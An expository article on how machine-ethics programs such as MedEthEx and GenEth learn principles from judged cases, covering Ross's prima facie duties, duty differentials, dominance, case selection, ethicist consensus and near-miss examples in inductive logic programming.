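# Choosing and generating training cases for learning ethical principles

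## How a machine learns an ethical rule from judged cases

A *principle learner* is a computer program that learns an ethical rule, called a *principle*, from examples. Each example starts with a *case*, which describes a situation where someone must choose between two actions. A person judges which action is ethically better. After a number of such judgments, the program looks for an explicit principle that agrees with all of them, then applies it to cases that nobody has judged. This research began in the mid-2000s within machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines' behaviour towards people ethically acceptable.

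The early systems learned from a handful of cases, so each case strongly affects the resulting rule, and a badly chosen set can leave whole kinds of situation to guesswork. The reason depends on how the learner uses each case.

### Duties that can outweigh one another

These programs are based on the ethical theory of the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) held that we have several basic obligations, which he called *prima facie* duties. They include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, doing good and not injuring others. A *prima facie* duty always counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and, on the way, comes across an accident whose victims need first aid. Ross judges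 that the duty to help the victims outweighs the promise, so the person should stop, although the promise still counts in favour of walking on.

Ross gave some guidance on how to weigh duties. He thought the duty not to harm was more stringent than the duty to do good, so killing one person to keep another alive is not generally justifiable. He also imagined a case in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thought the promise should be kept, and that only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it. He did not say how much greater, and he offered no way to locate the point between one extra unit of good and the roadside accident where the verdict changes.

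Ross deliberately gave no rule for weighing duties against each other. He wrote that a person weighing them can reach a "considered opinion (it is never more)", and he compared this to judging a poem, where nobody deduces the beauty of the whole from the beauties and defects of its parts. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, write that Ross denies there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty. John Rawls thought that a theory with no account of how to weigh its principles was only "half a conception".

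Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, objected on more practical grounds that if intuition settles every conflict between duties, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty on their side is the important one. Their remedy was to collect cases on which ethicists agree and let a program find the rule implicit in the answers. This goes against Ross, who saw no such rule. Their claim is limited, though, because they looked for a rule only within one narrow type of dilemma, with few duties and only two possible actions.

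### Turning a case into numbers

MedEthEx, a program that Anderson and colleagues built, advises a healthcare worker on a dilemma. Her patient, a competent adult, has refused the treatment she recommended, and she must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties are relevant to the choice: preventing harm (nonmaleficence), improving the patient's life (beneficence) and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of external constraints, such as family pressure or lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

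Each action gets a whole number for each duty, on a scale from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. For preventing harm, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. For beneficence, −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly. Autonomy has only three values here: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. Nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on the patient, so −2 never arises.

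Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an otherwise probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists' verdict is that the worker should accept. In numbers:

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Accept minus try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Beneficence | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |

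The last column holds the *duty differentials*, which measure how much better one action satisfies each duty than the other does. A negative differential means the other action satisfies the duty better. The learner now represents the antibiotic case only as the triple (−4, −4, 3).

That is a strong assumption. Anderson and Anderson (2014) state it openly in *GenEth*, their paper on a later program of the same family, where they say that ethically an action consists only of the degrees to which it involves the relevant features. Ross, by contrast, held that the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature. If it matters to the verdict that the patient has small children, but no duty on the list takes this into account, two cases that deserve different answers are reduced to the same three numbers. Subtraction discards a little more information, because a differential of 2 can come from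 +1 against −1 or from +2 against 0, and the learner cannot tell these apart.

### Examples, and rules that fit them

One judgment gives the learner two examples. Accepting is better than trying again in the antibiotic case, so (−4, −4, 3) is a *positive example* of the relation "the first action is ethically better than the second". Swapping the actions reverses every sign and produces a *negative example*, (4, 4, −3), for which the relation is false.

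Inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning whose output is a set of logical rules, can find a rule from such material. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) introduces it with a toy problem. Four people report whether they are happy, and the program has background facts about their jobs and whether they enjoy Lego. The one happy person is a Lego builder who enjoys Lego. The other builder does not enjoy it, and the remaining two are estate agents. An ILP system can use these four examples to produce the rule that anyone who builds Lego for a living and enjoys it is happy.

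In the toy problem, four examples were enough to learn the rule, and anybody can read it and object to it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) recommends ILP for ethics on these two grounds, since judged examples are scarce and people need to understand the rule.

A rule is *complete* if it covers every positive example and *consistent* if it covers no negative one. ILP systems generally aim to cover as many positive and as few negative examples as they can. Anderson and colleagues set a stricter target, a rule that is both complete and consistent.

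Without some restriction on the form of a rule the search would have no end, so the designer has to fix one. In MedEthEx and its successors a principle is a list of alternative clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for every duty differential. In symbols, action *a* is ethically better than action *b* if, for at least one clause *j*,

Δ₁ ≥ v₁ⱼ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂ⱼ and … and Δₙ ≥ vₙⱼ,

where Δᵢ is the differential for duty *i* (the value for *a* minus the value for *b*) and vᵢⱼ is the minimum that clause *j* sets for it. All the minimums within a clause must hold, but one satisfied clause is enough.

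The learner can begin with the most permissive principle and tighten it. With the antibiotic case alone, it starts from a clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest value a differential can take. This clause covers everything, including the negative example (4, 4, −3). Raising the autonomy minimum to −2 excludes that example and still covers the positive one.

In a second case, the refusal is less than fully autonomous, some harm and some benefit are at stake, and the ethicist says to try again. The positive example is (2, 2, −2) and the negative example is (−2, −2, 2). The existing clause covers both, which makes the principle inconsistent. Raising the autonomy minimum to 3 excludes the negative example but also the new positive one, so the learner needs another clause. One with a minimum of −1 for preventing harm and −2 for autonomy is enough, and the two clauses together are complete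 and consistent.

A clause with the minimum of −1 on beneficence instead of on preventing harm would have fitted the two judgments equally well. The full set of rules that fit the judgments so far, the *candidate rules*, can be large. Completeness and consistency are also relative to the examples in hand. For a refusal that is less than fully autonomous with no harm at stake, the two-clause principle contradicts itself by ranking accepting and trying again each above the other.

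### The eighteen cases of the treatment dilemma

MedEthEx learned four clauses from four judged cases. Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases of the dilemma and plot them all, but they tabulate the duty values of only the four used for training. The grid below is a reconstruction from their definitions. It assumes that each case has a level of harm and a level of benefit at stake, each 0, 1 or 2, and a refusal that is or isn't fully autonomous. On each of the first two duties, accepting the refusal then scores minus the level at stake, and trying again scores plus that level.

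These are the published clauses. A minimum of −4 constrains nothing.

| Clause | Preventing harm | Beneficence | Autonomy | Cases it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | 9 |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 | 2 |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 | 6 |
| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 | 1 |

The last column comes from applying the clauses in turn to the reconstructed grid, and it matches the coverage that Anderson and colleagues report for each clause. The verdicts are:

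| Harm at stake | Fully autonomous, benefit 0 | Fully autonomous, benefit 1 | Fully autonomous, benefit 2 | Not fully autonomous, benefit 0 | Not fully autonomous, benefit 1 | Not fully autonomous, benefit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Try again | Try again | Try again |

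Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and either some harm or a large benefit is at stake. A harm level of 1 is enough to justify another attempt, while benefit must reach 2, which fits Ross's view that not harming is the weightier duty.

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted values. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as working that way, but Anderson and colleagues had rejected linear weights as not expressive enough, and for this dilemma they were right. Let H be the weight of preventing harm and A the weight of autonomy, and consider two cases with no benefit at stake. When the refusal is not fully autonomous and harm is 1, the verdict is to try again. The differentials in favour of trying again are 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy, so 2H must exceed 2A. When the refusal is fully autonomous and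 harm is 2, the verdict is to accept, so 3A must exceed 4H. Both conditions cannot hold if A is positive, and A must be positive for the worker to accept a fully autonomous refusal when nothing else is at stake. Alternative clauses avoid this contradiction because full autonomy can decide a case by itself, whatever the other duties add up to.

### Dominance

A judgment about one cell of the grid usually settles others. If the worker should accept a refusal when severe harm is at stake, she should also accept it when the harm is milder and everything else is the same. This inference relies on *dominance*, the assumption that strengthening the reasons for the better action never reverses the verdict. On the grid, less harm, less benefit and fuller autonomy all strengthen the reasons for accepting. A verdict of "accept" therefore also holds in every cell with no more harm or benefit and no less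 autonomy, and a verdict of "try again" also holds in every cell with at least as much harm and benefit and no more autonomy.

Anderson and colleagues call this a "commonsense inference". It is sound only if every differential matches or exceeds its counterpart in a positive training case, though their wording suggests that one is enough. Principles made of minimums always satisfy dominance, because raising a differential cannot make it fall below a minimum. The assumption also fits Ross's view that the right act has the greatest balance of considerations for it over considerations against it, since adding to the considerations for an act cannot worsen its balance.

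Lawyers call this kind of reasoning about precedent *a fortiori* argument. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) uses two trade-secret disputes to show what happens when past decisions conflict with this reasoning. In both cases, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product was open to reverse engineering. In the first, the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, but still won. In the second, the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deceit. Both differences strengthened the plaintiff's position, yet the defendant won. A new dispute involving both disclosure and deceit, with the other facts unchanged, would have to go to the plaintiff by the first precedent and to the defendant by the second. Common law courts can resolve the conflict by following the more recent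 decision of the higher court, but ethicists have no such hierarchy.

A principle learner cannot fit both judgments in such a pair. Suppose an ethicist would accept a less than fully autonomous refusal when harm is 2 and benefit is 1, but would try again when harm is only 1. The positive example for accepting is (−4, −2, 2), and the other judgment makes (−2, −2, 2) a negative example. Any clause low enough to admit the positive example also admits the negative one, so no principle of this form is both complete and consistent. Either one judgment is mistaken or the description is missing a relevant feature.

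When dominance holds, one judgment can settle many cases. Judging that a fully autonomous refusal should be accepted when harm and benefit are both 2 settles all nine fully autonomous cells. Where autonomy is less than full, judging that trying again is right at harm 1 and benefit 1 also settles the three cells with more harm, more benefit or more of both. It does not settle harm 2 with benefit 0, where one reason for trying again is stronger and the other is weaker. MedEthEx's learner still extends a clause to cases like this when it has no negative examples there, which Anderson and colleagues call "somewhat speculative", and corrects the clause if a counterexample turns up.

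The choice of cells to judge determines how much of the grid is left to guesswork. Four judgments can fix all 18 verdicts by dominance alone. The first is to accept a fully autonomous refusal with harm 2 and benefit 2. The other three are for refusals that are less than fully autonomous: accept at harm 0 and benefit 1, try again at harm 1 and benefit 0, and try again at harm 0 and benefit 2. If all four judgments are instead about fully autonomous refusals, they fix at most nine verdicts and give no information about when to try again.

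A case can enter the training set in three ways. An ethicist can supply it from the literature or from experience. A program can generate it by varying an existing case or filling in a template. Or the learner can choose a case and ask a person to judge it, which is called a *query*.

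## Cases supplied by ethicists

MedEthEx's cases and verdicts came from experts in medical ethics. Anderson and colleagues relied on the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had written a book on making decisions for other people, and on their own team's ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. They chose medicine partly because they expected more agreement there than in other branches of applied ethics. Healthcare workers are also likely to know which duties a case involves, and how strongly.

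### The four training cases

In one of the four cases, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, and the worker should accept the refusal.

In the virus case, the illness will run its course with or without treatment. A medication could ease some of the symptoms, but the patient refuses it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal is not fully autonomous, since it rests on false information. The verdict is still to accept his refusal, because the medication would do so little good.

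In the chemotherapy case, a man with incurable cancer refuses more chemotherapy, which would let him live a few months longer, fairly free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because otherwise he will die sooner and lose time he might later have wanted.

In the surgery case, a man has a very large benign growth on his face. It has led to repeated rejection and damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast. His doctor thinks that depression is causing the refusal and that the operation could vastly improve his life, so the doctor should try again.

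The table gives the values for preventing harm, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the clause that the learner produced for each case, leaving out minimums of −4.

| Case | Right action | Accept | Try again | Differentials for the right action | Resulting clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | −4, −4, 3 | Autonomy ≥ 3 |
| Virus | Accept | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −2, 2 | Harm ≥ −1, beneficence ≥ −3, autonomy ≥ −1 |
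| Chemotherapy | Try again | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | 2, 2, −2 | Harm ≥ 1, autonomy ≥ −2 |
| Surgery | Try again | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, 4, −2 | Beneficence ≥ 3, autonomy ≥ −2 |

Swapping the actions gave four negative examples, so the learner had eight in total. Anderson and colleagues claim that these were enough to produce a principle that covers the other 14 cases of the dilemma. They also claim that the principle supports Ross's view that causing harm matters more than failing to do good, because when a refusal is not fully autonomous, any harm justifies another attempt, but a benefit must be large to justify one.

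### Two verdicts the cases leave open

The calculation below, which does not appear in the article, checks this second claim using only the published values. It relies only on dominance, so it counts a verdict as settled only when one of the four judgments implies it.

The antibiotic case settles the nine cells where the refusal is fully autonomous. Where it is not, the virus case gives "accept" for the two cells with no harm and a benefit of 0 or 1. The chemotherapy case gives "try again" for the four cells where harm and benefit are both at least 1, and the surgery case adds the cell with no harm and a benefit of 2. That leaves two of the 18 cells, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous, no benefit is at stake, and the harm is 1 or 2. A patient with a dirty cut who refuses a tetanus booster because of a false rumour might be in one of these cells, since the injection can prevent harm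 but will not make his life better than it was.

Dominance allows three ways of filling the two cells. It rules out only the combination of trying again when the harm is mild and accepting when it is severe.

| Some harm, no benefit | Severe harm, no benefit | How harm compares with lost benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | Try again | Harm weighs more: some harm is enough, but a benefit must be large |
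| Accept | Try again | They weigh the same: either must be large |
| Accept | Accept | Harm weighs less: a large benefit is enough alone, but harm never is |

All three rules agree with all four judgments, so the ethicists' verdicts on the training cases are equally compatible with ranking harm above or below lost benefit, and they give Ross no support on this point.

The ranking came from how the learner builds clauses. The chemotherapy case is the positive example (2, 2, −2), and the virus case with its actions swapped is the negative example (0, 2, −2). Only the harm differential separates them, so the learner sets a minimum of 1 on harm. With an autonomy minimum of −2, the clause then excludes every negative example, and the learner adds no further conditions. Adding a minimum of 1 on beneficence would have fitted the eight examples just as well, but would have restricted the clause to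 cases where some benefit is also at stake. The chemotherapy patient stood to lose a benefit as well as suffer a harm, so nobody had to decide whether the harm would have been enough on its own.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation is biased toward constraining as few duties as possible and that other sets of clauses would also cover the positive cases. They do not connect this bias with their conclusion about Ross. Their rule may still be the right one. They plot the other 14 cases as positive examples, so somebody had already decided which action was better in each, and they mention testing the principle on further cases. But they neither list the verdicts on those 14 cases nor say who gave them, and any support for Ross would have to come from those verdicts.

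One more judgment might have closed the gap. If an ethicist had judged a case with some harm and no benefit and said to try again, the same answer would have followed by dominance for the case with severe harm. If the ethicist had said to accept, the severe case would have needed its own judgment. The team could even have kept to four cases by replacing the chemotherapy story with one in which only harm was at stake, provided the ethicist said to try again in that case too.

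Critics of the project have also overestimated how many cases the rule is based on. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes the learner as working through variations that "cover all the possible cases".

### GenEth builds its duties as it goes

The designers of MedEthEx chose the duties and their scales before training. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, builds both through a dialogue with an ethicist. It starts with no ethical features and a principle that treats every action as equally good.

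The ethicist describes a type of dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases into GenEth one at a time. For each case, she says which action is better, which features matter, and to what degree each feature is present or absent. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise it if the reverse is true. It also works out how far each scale must extend to cover the values entered so far.

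Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the method with six cases about whether a car should take control from a driver who is speeding, straying out of the lane or about to hit something. The table gives the differentials for the better action, and "harm" stands for preventing imminent harm to people.

| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
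| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The driver, alone, brakes for a hay bale, cannot change lanes, and will be hit from behind if the braking is sudden | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
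| The driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| The driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead and cannot change lanes | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

After the clear-lane case, the principle has a single condition, an autonomy differential of at least −1. The weaving case conflicts with this principle because swapping the case's actions gives an autonomy differential of 2, so the principle would also favour leaving the weaving driver alone. GenEth then adds a minimum of −1 on lane-keeping to the existing clause and creates a second clause, which favours an action that is at least 1 better on lane-keeping.

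The hospital case introduces two features, speed and harm, but it already fits the principle, so the clauses stay as they are. The hay bale requires wider scales for collisions and harm, and it forces the program to add a third clause. After all six cases there are five clauses, and an action is ethically better than the alternative if at least one of them holds:

- it is at least 1 better on lane-keeping;
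- it is at least 1 better on preventing collisions;
- it is at least 1 better on preventing harm;
- it is at least 1 better on the speed limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm;
- it is at most 1 worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

Anderson and Anderson accept that so few cases cannot cover everything a driving system should do, and the rule gives some plainly wrong verdicts in situations unlike the six. A calculation from their table gives 18,225 possible combinations of the five differentials on the scales that the six cases require. Dominance settles about 18% of these, counting each case and its reverse. Many of the other combinations would never occur on a road, so the percentage overstates the shortfall. Still, the learner has to extrapolate over far more of the space here than in the treatment dilemma, where dominance settled 16 of 18 cells.

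One of the six judgments, on the hay-bale case, adds nothing to that 18%. That case equals or exceeds the one with the person ahead on every differential, so anyone who accepts dominance and has judged the person-ahead case has also settled the hay-bale case. The hay-bale case did show that GenEth's scales were too narrow, but its verdict was redundant. An ethicist who picks cases because they make distinct and vivid stories can't easily notice such redundancy.

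### Contradictions that expose a missing feature

GenEth can detect when an ethicist has given opposite verdicts on two cases with identical descriptions. Anderson and Anderson reason that, if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the descriptions omit. Either a relevant feature is present in only one case, or both cases have the feature to different degrees and the scale is too coarse to record the difference.

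Suppose an ethicist says that the car should take over from a speeding driver, but later says that it should not take over from a driver who is speeding to a hospital. If the only features are autonomy and the speed limit, the two cases are identical and her verdicts contradict each other. When asked how the cases differ, she names the danger to the passenger, and GenEth adds a duty to prevent harm. Or suppose she would take over from a driver far above the limit but not from one slightly above it. These verdicts contradict each other if the scale has only one step for speeding, and adding a second step removes the contradiction.

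This addresses part of the problem with reducing cases to numbers, because the ethicist no longer has to foresee every relevant feature. But the program can detect a missing feature only if somebody supplies two cases that contradict each other without it. If nobody thinks to include a patient with small children, the program won't prompt the ethicist to add dependants as a feature, and the principle will leave them out.

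The remedy can also preserve a mistaken verdict, because an ethicist can always keep both verdicts by naming some difference between the cases. GenEth cannot tell whether that difference is a real moral distinction or an excuse. Anderson and Anderson's reasoning applies only if the original verdicts were correct, and the ethicist who gave them also decides whether they were.

Hooker and Kim object to the scales themselves. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for fraud, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price for 10,000 shareholders. They argue that the system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to condemn this, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would benefit.

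The arithmetic in this objection assumes that the system adds up the duties, which a principle made of minimums doesn't do. A single condition on autonomy makes MedEthEx accept every fully autonomous refusal, however much harm or benefit is at stake, and a similar condition could protect the manager however many shareholders there are. The example does expose a weakness in the inputs, though. Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of an effect, its duration and the number of people affected into one level for each duty, so somebody has to decide where a small gain for 10,000 people belongs on a short scale.

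GenEth's help system can suggest what type of case might refine the principle further. Anderson and Anderson mention this function in one sentence and do not explain how the system generates suggestions. The ethicist still has to invent a realistic situation of that type and judge it.

Besides assisted driving, they used GenEth for medication reminders, search and rescue, and the treatment dilemma from MedEthEx. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) extended the approach to an eldercare robot, in simulation and in hardware. The robot's principle also comes from cases on which ethicists agree.

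### Boards, courts, trainers and teachers

A professional body can also supply judged cases. SIROCCO, a program by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, uses rulings by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The board considers a situation that an engineer has faced, rules on whether the conduct was ethical, and cites the parts of the professional code that support its ruling. According to Anderson and Anderson's survey of earlier work, SIROCCO predicts which stored principles and past cases are relevant to a new dilemma, without making a judgment. It is therefore not a principle learner, but its cases have an advantage over a research team's own stories. The board wrote its rulings and reasons for practising engineers, so nobody selected the cases to suit a learning algorithm. However, a board rules only on the questions that reach it, so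 dilemmas that engineers rarely raise will be rare in the collection.

Courts produce far more judgments than ethicists do, and recent work on learning rules from cases uses them. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a logic-programming tool that models and explains legal decisions and uses ILP to learn from them. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) sets the task of deriving rules from groups of five to ten precedents, each with its facts, the course of the litigation, the legal analysis and the judgment. A rule must apply to more than half of the precedents in its group. This excludes rules that describe only one odd case, but it also excludes genuine exceptions. Each of MedEthEx's four clauses applies to only one of its four training cases, so none would meet this requirement.

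Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, get their cases from the person who trains a customer-service chatbot. They start from the premise that company codes call for honesty or empathy without specifying what these require in a given conversation. The trainer enters customers' requests and possible responses, and marks each response as ethical or unethical. An inductive logic programming (ILP) program called ILED then revises its rule as each case arrives.

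In the first case, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without any evidence, and the trainer marks the response as unethical. From this case alone, the program learns the rule that every answer is unethical. After the trainer adds an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers that lack evidence. MedEthEx would have avoided the first mistake because it compares two actions, so every verdict also provides a negative example. The chatbot's trainer judges one response at a time and has to supply acceptable ones separately.

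Later, the trainer enters a response that exploits the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief, and marks it as acceptable. The rule then forbids answers that lack evidence or spread false beliefs. Dyoub and colleagues had also wanted to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers by provoking fear, rage or sadness. But with the features available, no rule that fits the trainer's verdict on this one case can forbid exploiting emotions as such. The program cannot detect this conflict, because its rule fits every case it has received.

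Cases can also come from a robot's daily work. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes an imaginary robot, Hal, that works in a home for older people, many of them diabetic. Hal consults a human teacher, Robin, whenever it faces a new ethical situation. One resident, Carla, asks Hal to take insulin for her from another resident, Dave. Robin asks whether Dave is diabetic, because taking insulin from a diabetic would harm him. From six annotated situations, Hal learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless that person is known not to be diabetic.

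In this arrangement, Robin supplies the relevant feature as well as the verdict. All six situations involve a person who has insulin, and they differ only in whether Hal knows that this person is not diabetic. So neither Carla's need for the insulin nor Dave's consent can affect the rule. If Hal knows that Dave isn't diabetic, the rule does not forbid taking his insulin without asking him.

In a second example, Dave wants to go out for coffee during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Hal learns that taking someone out is unethical if they have tested positive. If Hal has no information about a resident's health, the insulin rule forbids the action, whereas the COVID rule allows it. Dyoub and colleagues do not discuss this difference, and none of the annotated situations in the COVID example distinguishes a resident who has tested negative from one who has never been tested. They name the scarcity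 of training examples as one of their main challenges and plan to collect a large number of ethical scenarios.

Newer learning methods still need someone to describe and judge the cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns its tasks through rewards but makes moral decisions in a separate module, using a learned theory of reasons. In its example, the morally relevant facts are whether there are people on a bridge and whether there are people in the water. The theory can use only facts that the module recognises, a limit it shares with Hal's rules.

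*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a pretrained model that takes labelled examples from a new domain and produces a rule without retraining. Its rules have the same general form as a principle. Each example must be a complete list of yes-or-no facts, so the scale from −2 to +2 would need recoding. If the examples fit several rules, as MedEthEx's did, the choice between them would depend on the model's pretraining, which an ethicist could examine less easily than an explicit preference for short clauses.

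### Admitting only cases on which ethicists agree

Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethical experts agree on the answers. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) turned this into a formal requirement that the training set consist of cases whose right answer ethicists agree on.

Anderson and Anderson begin their defence by observing that people who disagree about ethical theory often agree about particular cases. They expect agreement to be especially common about how machines should treat people, because they think people disagree less about this than about how to treat each other. They repeated this expectation in the 2018 journal version of GenEth. They hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus. They add that when ethicists disagree,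 GenEth can help by showing whether they differ about which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight each deserves.

The consensus behind the first system was among only two bioethicists and a member of the research team, and Anderson and colleagues report no vote or survey showing that others agreed. Anderson and Anderson later compared GenEth's verdicts with those of five ethicists. The treatment dilemma drew the most disagreement of the four domains, although a majority agreed with the program on every question.

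Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists' intuitions deserve this authority. They point to experiments in which irrelevant details of a situation changed people's moral judgments, and they argue that professionals do little better than anyone else. They admit in a footnote that their evidence about professionals is indirect, because the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

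Their stronger argument against keeping machines out of contested decisions is that "not making a choice is itself a choice". The strength of this argument depends on what the machine does. MedEthEx is an adviser, so it can decline to answer and leave the decision to the healthcare worker. But if a car declines to decide whether to take control, the driver stays in control, which is one of the two actions in the dilemma. Similarly, if a reminder system declines to decide whether to tell an overseer that a patient has refused a medication, nobody tells the overseer. The designer of such a machine has to choose a default for contested cases, and that choice is an ethical judgment that no consensus supports.

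Requiring ethicists to agree also tends to exclude the cases that would show where one duty begins to outweigh another, because ethicists are most likely to disagree when the reasons on each side are nearly balanced. Without these cases, a training set may include a trivial benefit that does not justify pressing a patient and an enormous one that does, with nothing in between. The learner's preference among clauses then determines where in that gap it places the threshold, as with harm in MedEthEx.

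The requirement restricts only the training cases. The learned principle still gives a verdict wherever one of its clauses applies, even where ethicists would disagree, and nothing in the verdict marks it as contested. Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional. They also suggest that a clause might one day carry a degree of certainty based on the size of the majority that agreed on its training cases. That would require keeping the contested cases and recording how the ethicists split.

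Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, question what agreed cases can show about ethical theory. Anderson and Anderson prefer Ross's duties to theories with a single principle because the duties allow for "needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock reply that this begs the question. They defend a form of utilitarianism that measures outcomes by pleasure and requires a good enough outcome, not the best one. They argue that this theory gives the same verdict as Ross's in the Andersons' example of a robot that must know when to override an elderly patient's wishes. If so, the example cannot show that the exceptions are needed.

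The theories give different answers in other cases, but it is doubtful that ethicists agree on them. Someone who counts only pleasure and displeasure has an obvious reason to try again in the antibiotic case, because another conversation takes little effort and might save the patient's life. Including this case in the training set as agreed assumes that a fully autonomous refusal should prevail, and the learner will produce a clause to that effect. The resulting machine could still behave in ways most medical ethicists would accept, but its principle is poor evidence for the theory that guided the choice of cases.

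Designers could instead keep the disagreement in the case set. Wagner, a roboticist at Penn State University, works on an architecture that draws its cases from several ethical frameworks because people have not agreed on a correct moral theory. In the test task, a robot helps older adults practise sorting pills and has to decide whether to give false encouragement to keep them engaged. A framework that forbids deception and one that judges actions by their benefit to the patient can each contribute cases, even if they support opposite answers. The architecture must then select an action, so the designer still has to decide how it chooses when the frameworks conflict.

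## Contrasting cases that change one feature at a time

Ethicists who write training cases usually describe whole situations, so two of their cases tend to differ in several ways. If the verdicts differ too, the learner cannot tell which differences were responsible. Three differences leave seven possibilities, since the change in verdict might have required any one of them, any two together, or all three. *Contrasting cases* differ in only one feature, so if their verdicts differ, that feature is responsible, at least in that setting.

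### Near misses

In 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston used this idea to teach a program concepts such as an arch made of toy blocks. His method relied on *near misses*, which closely resemble instances of a concept but are not instances. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* describes the procedure: start with one known instance, widen the definition to include other instances, and narrow it to exclude near misses.

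A first arch might consist of two upright blocks with a third on top. The program records how the blocks are related, but one example does not show which relations are essential. The teacher then presents the same blocks without the support relations and labels them "not an arch". Only support has changed, so the program marks it as required. In the next near miss the uprights touch, and the program learns that they must not. The lecturer in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* points out that the student has "learned something definite from a single example". A plain tower of blocks would teach the program less, because it differs from an arch in several ways.

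Two of MedEthEx's four training cases, the virus case and the chemotherapy case, happen to form a contrasting pair. Harm is at stake only in the chemotherapy case, and the verdict changes from accepting the patient's refusal to trying again to change the patient's mind. Every candidate rule must therefore have a clause that covers the chemotherapy case and applies only when trying again is better at preventing harm than accepting the refusal.

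Suppose that, instead of the virus case, the ethicists had judged a patient who refuses a useless but harmless pill, again without full autonomy. They would presumably have said to accept the refusal. But this case differs from the chemotherapy case in both harm and benefit, so the clause could set a minimum on harm, on benefit or on both. With the same number of judgments, the learner would have had more rules left to choose from.

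### Near misses for logical rules

Winston's teacher had to think of each near miss. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) automates the search for near misses with a program called GENME. GENME takes a rule that an ILP system has learned and an example that the rule covers, then looks for similar examples that the rule does not cover.

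Under one rule, A is the grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of C, and C is a parent of B. In the example family tree, Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is the father of her father, Tom. GENME replaces "male" with "female" and searches the tree for people who fit the altered rule. It ranks the results by how many names in the original explanation have to change. The closest result is Kate's grandmother, Jodie, because only Ian's name has to be replaced. GENME can also reverse both parent relations, which gives Ian's grandson, Mat, and changes two names.

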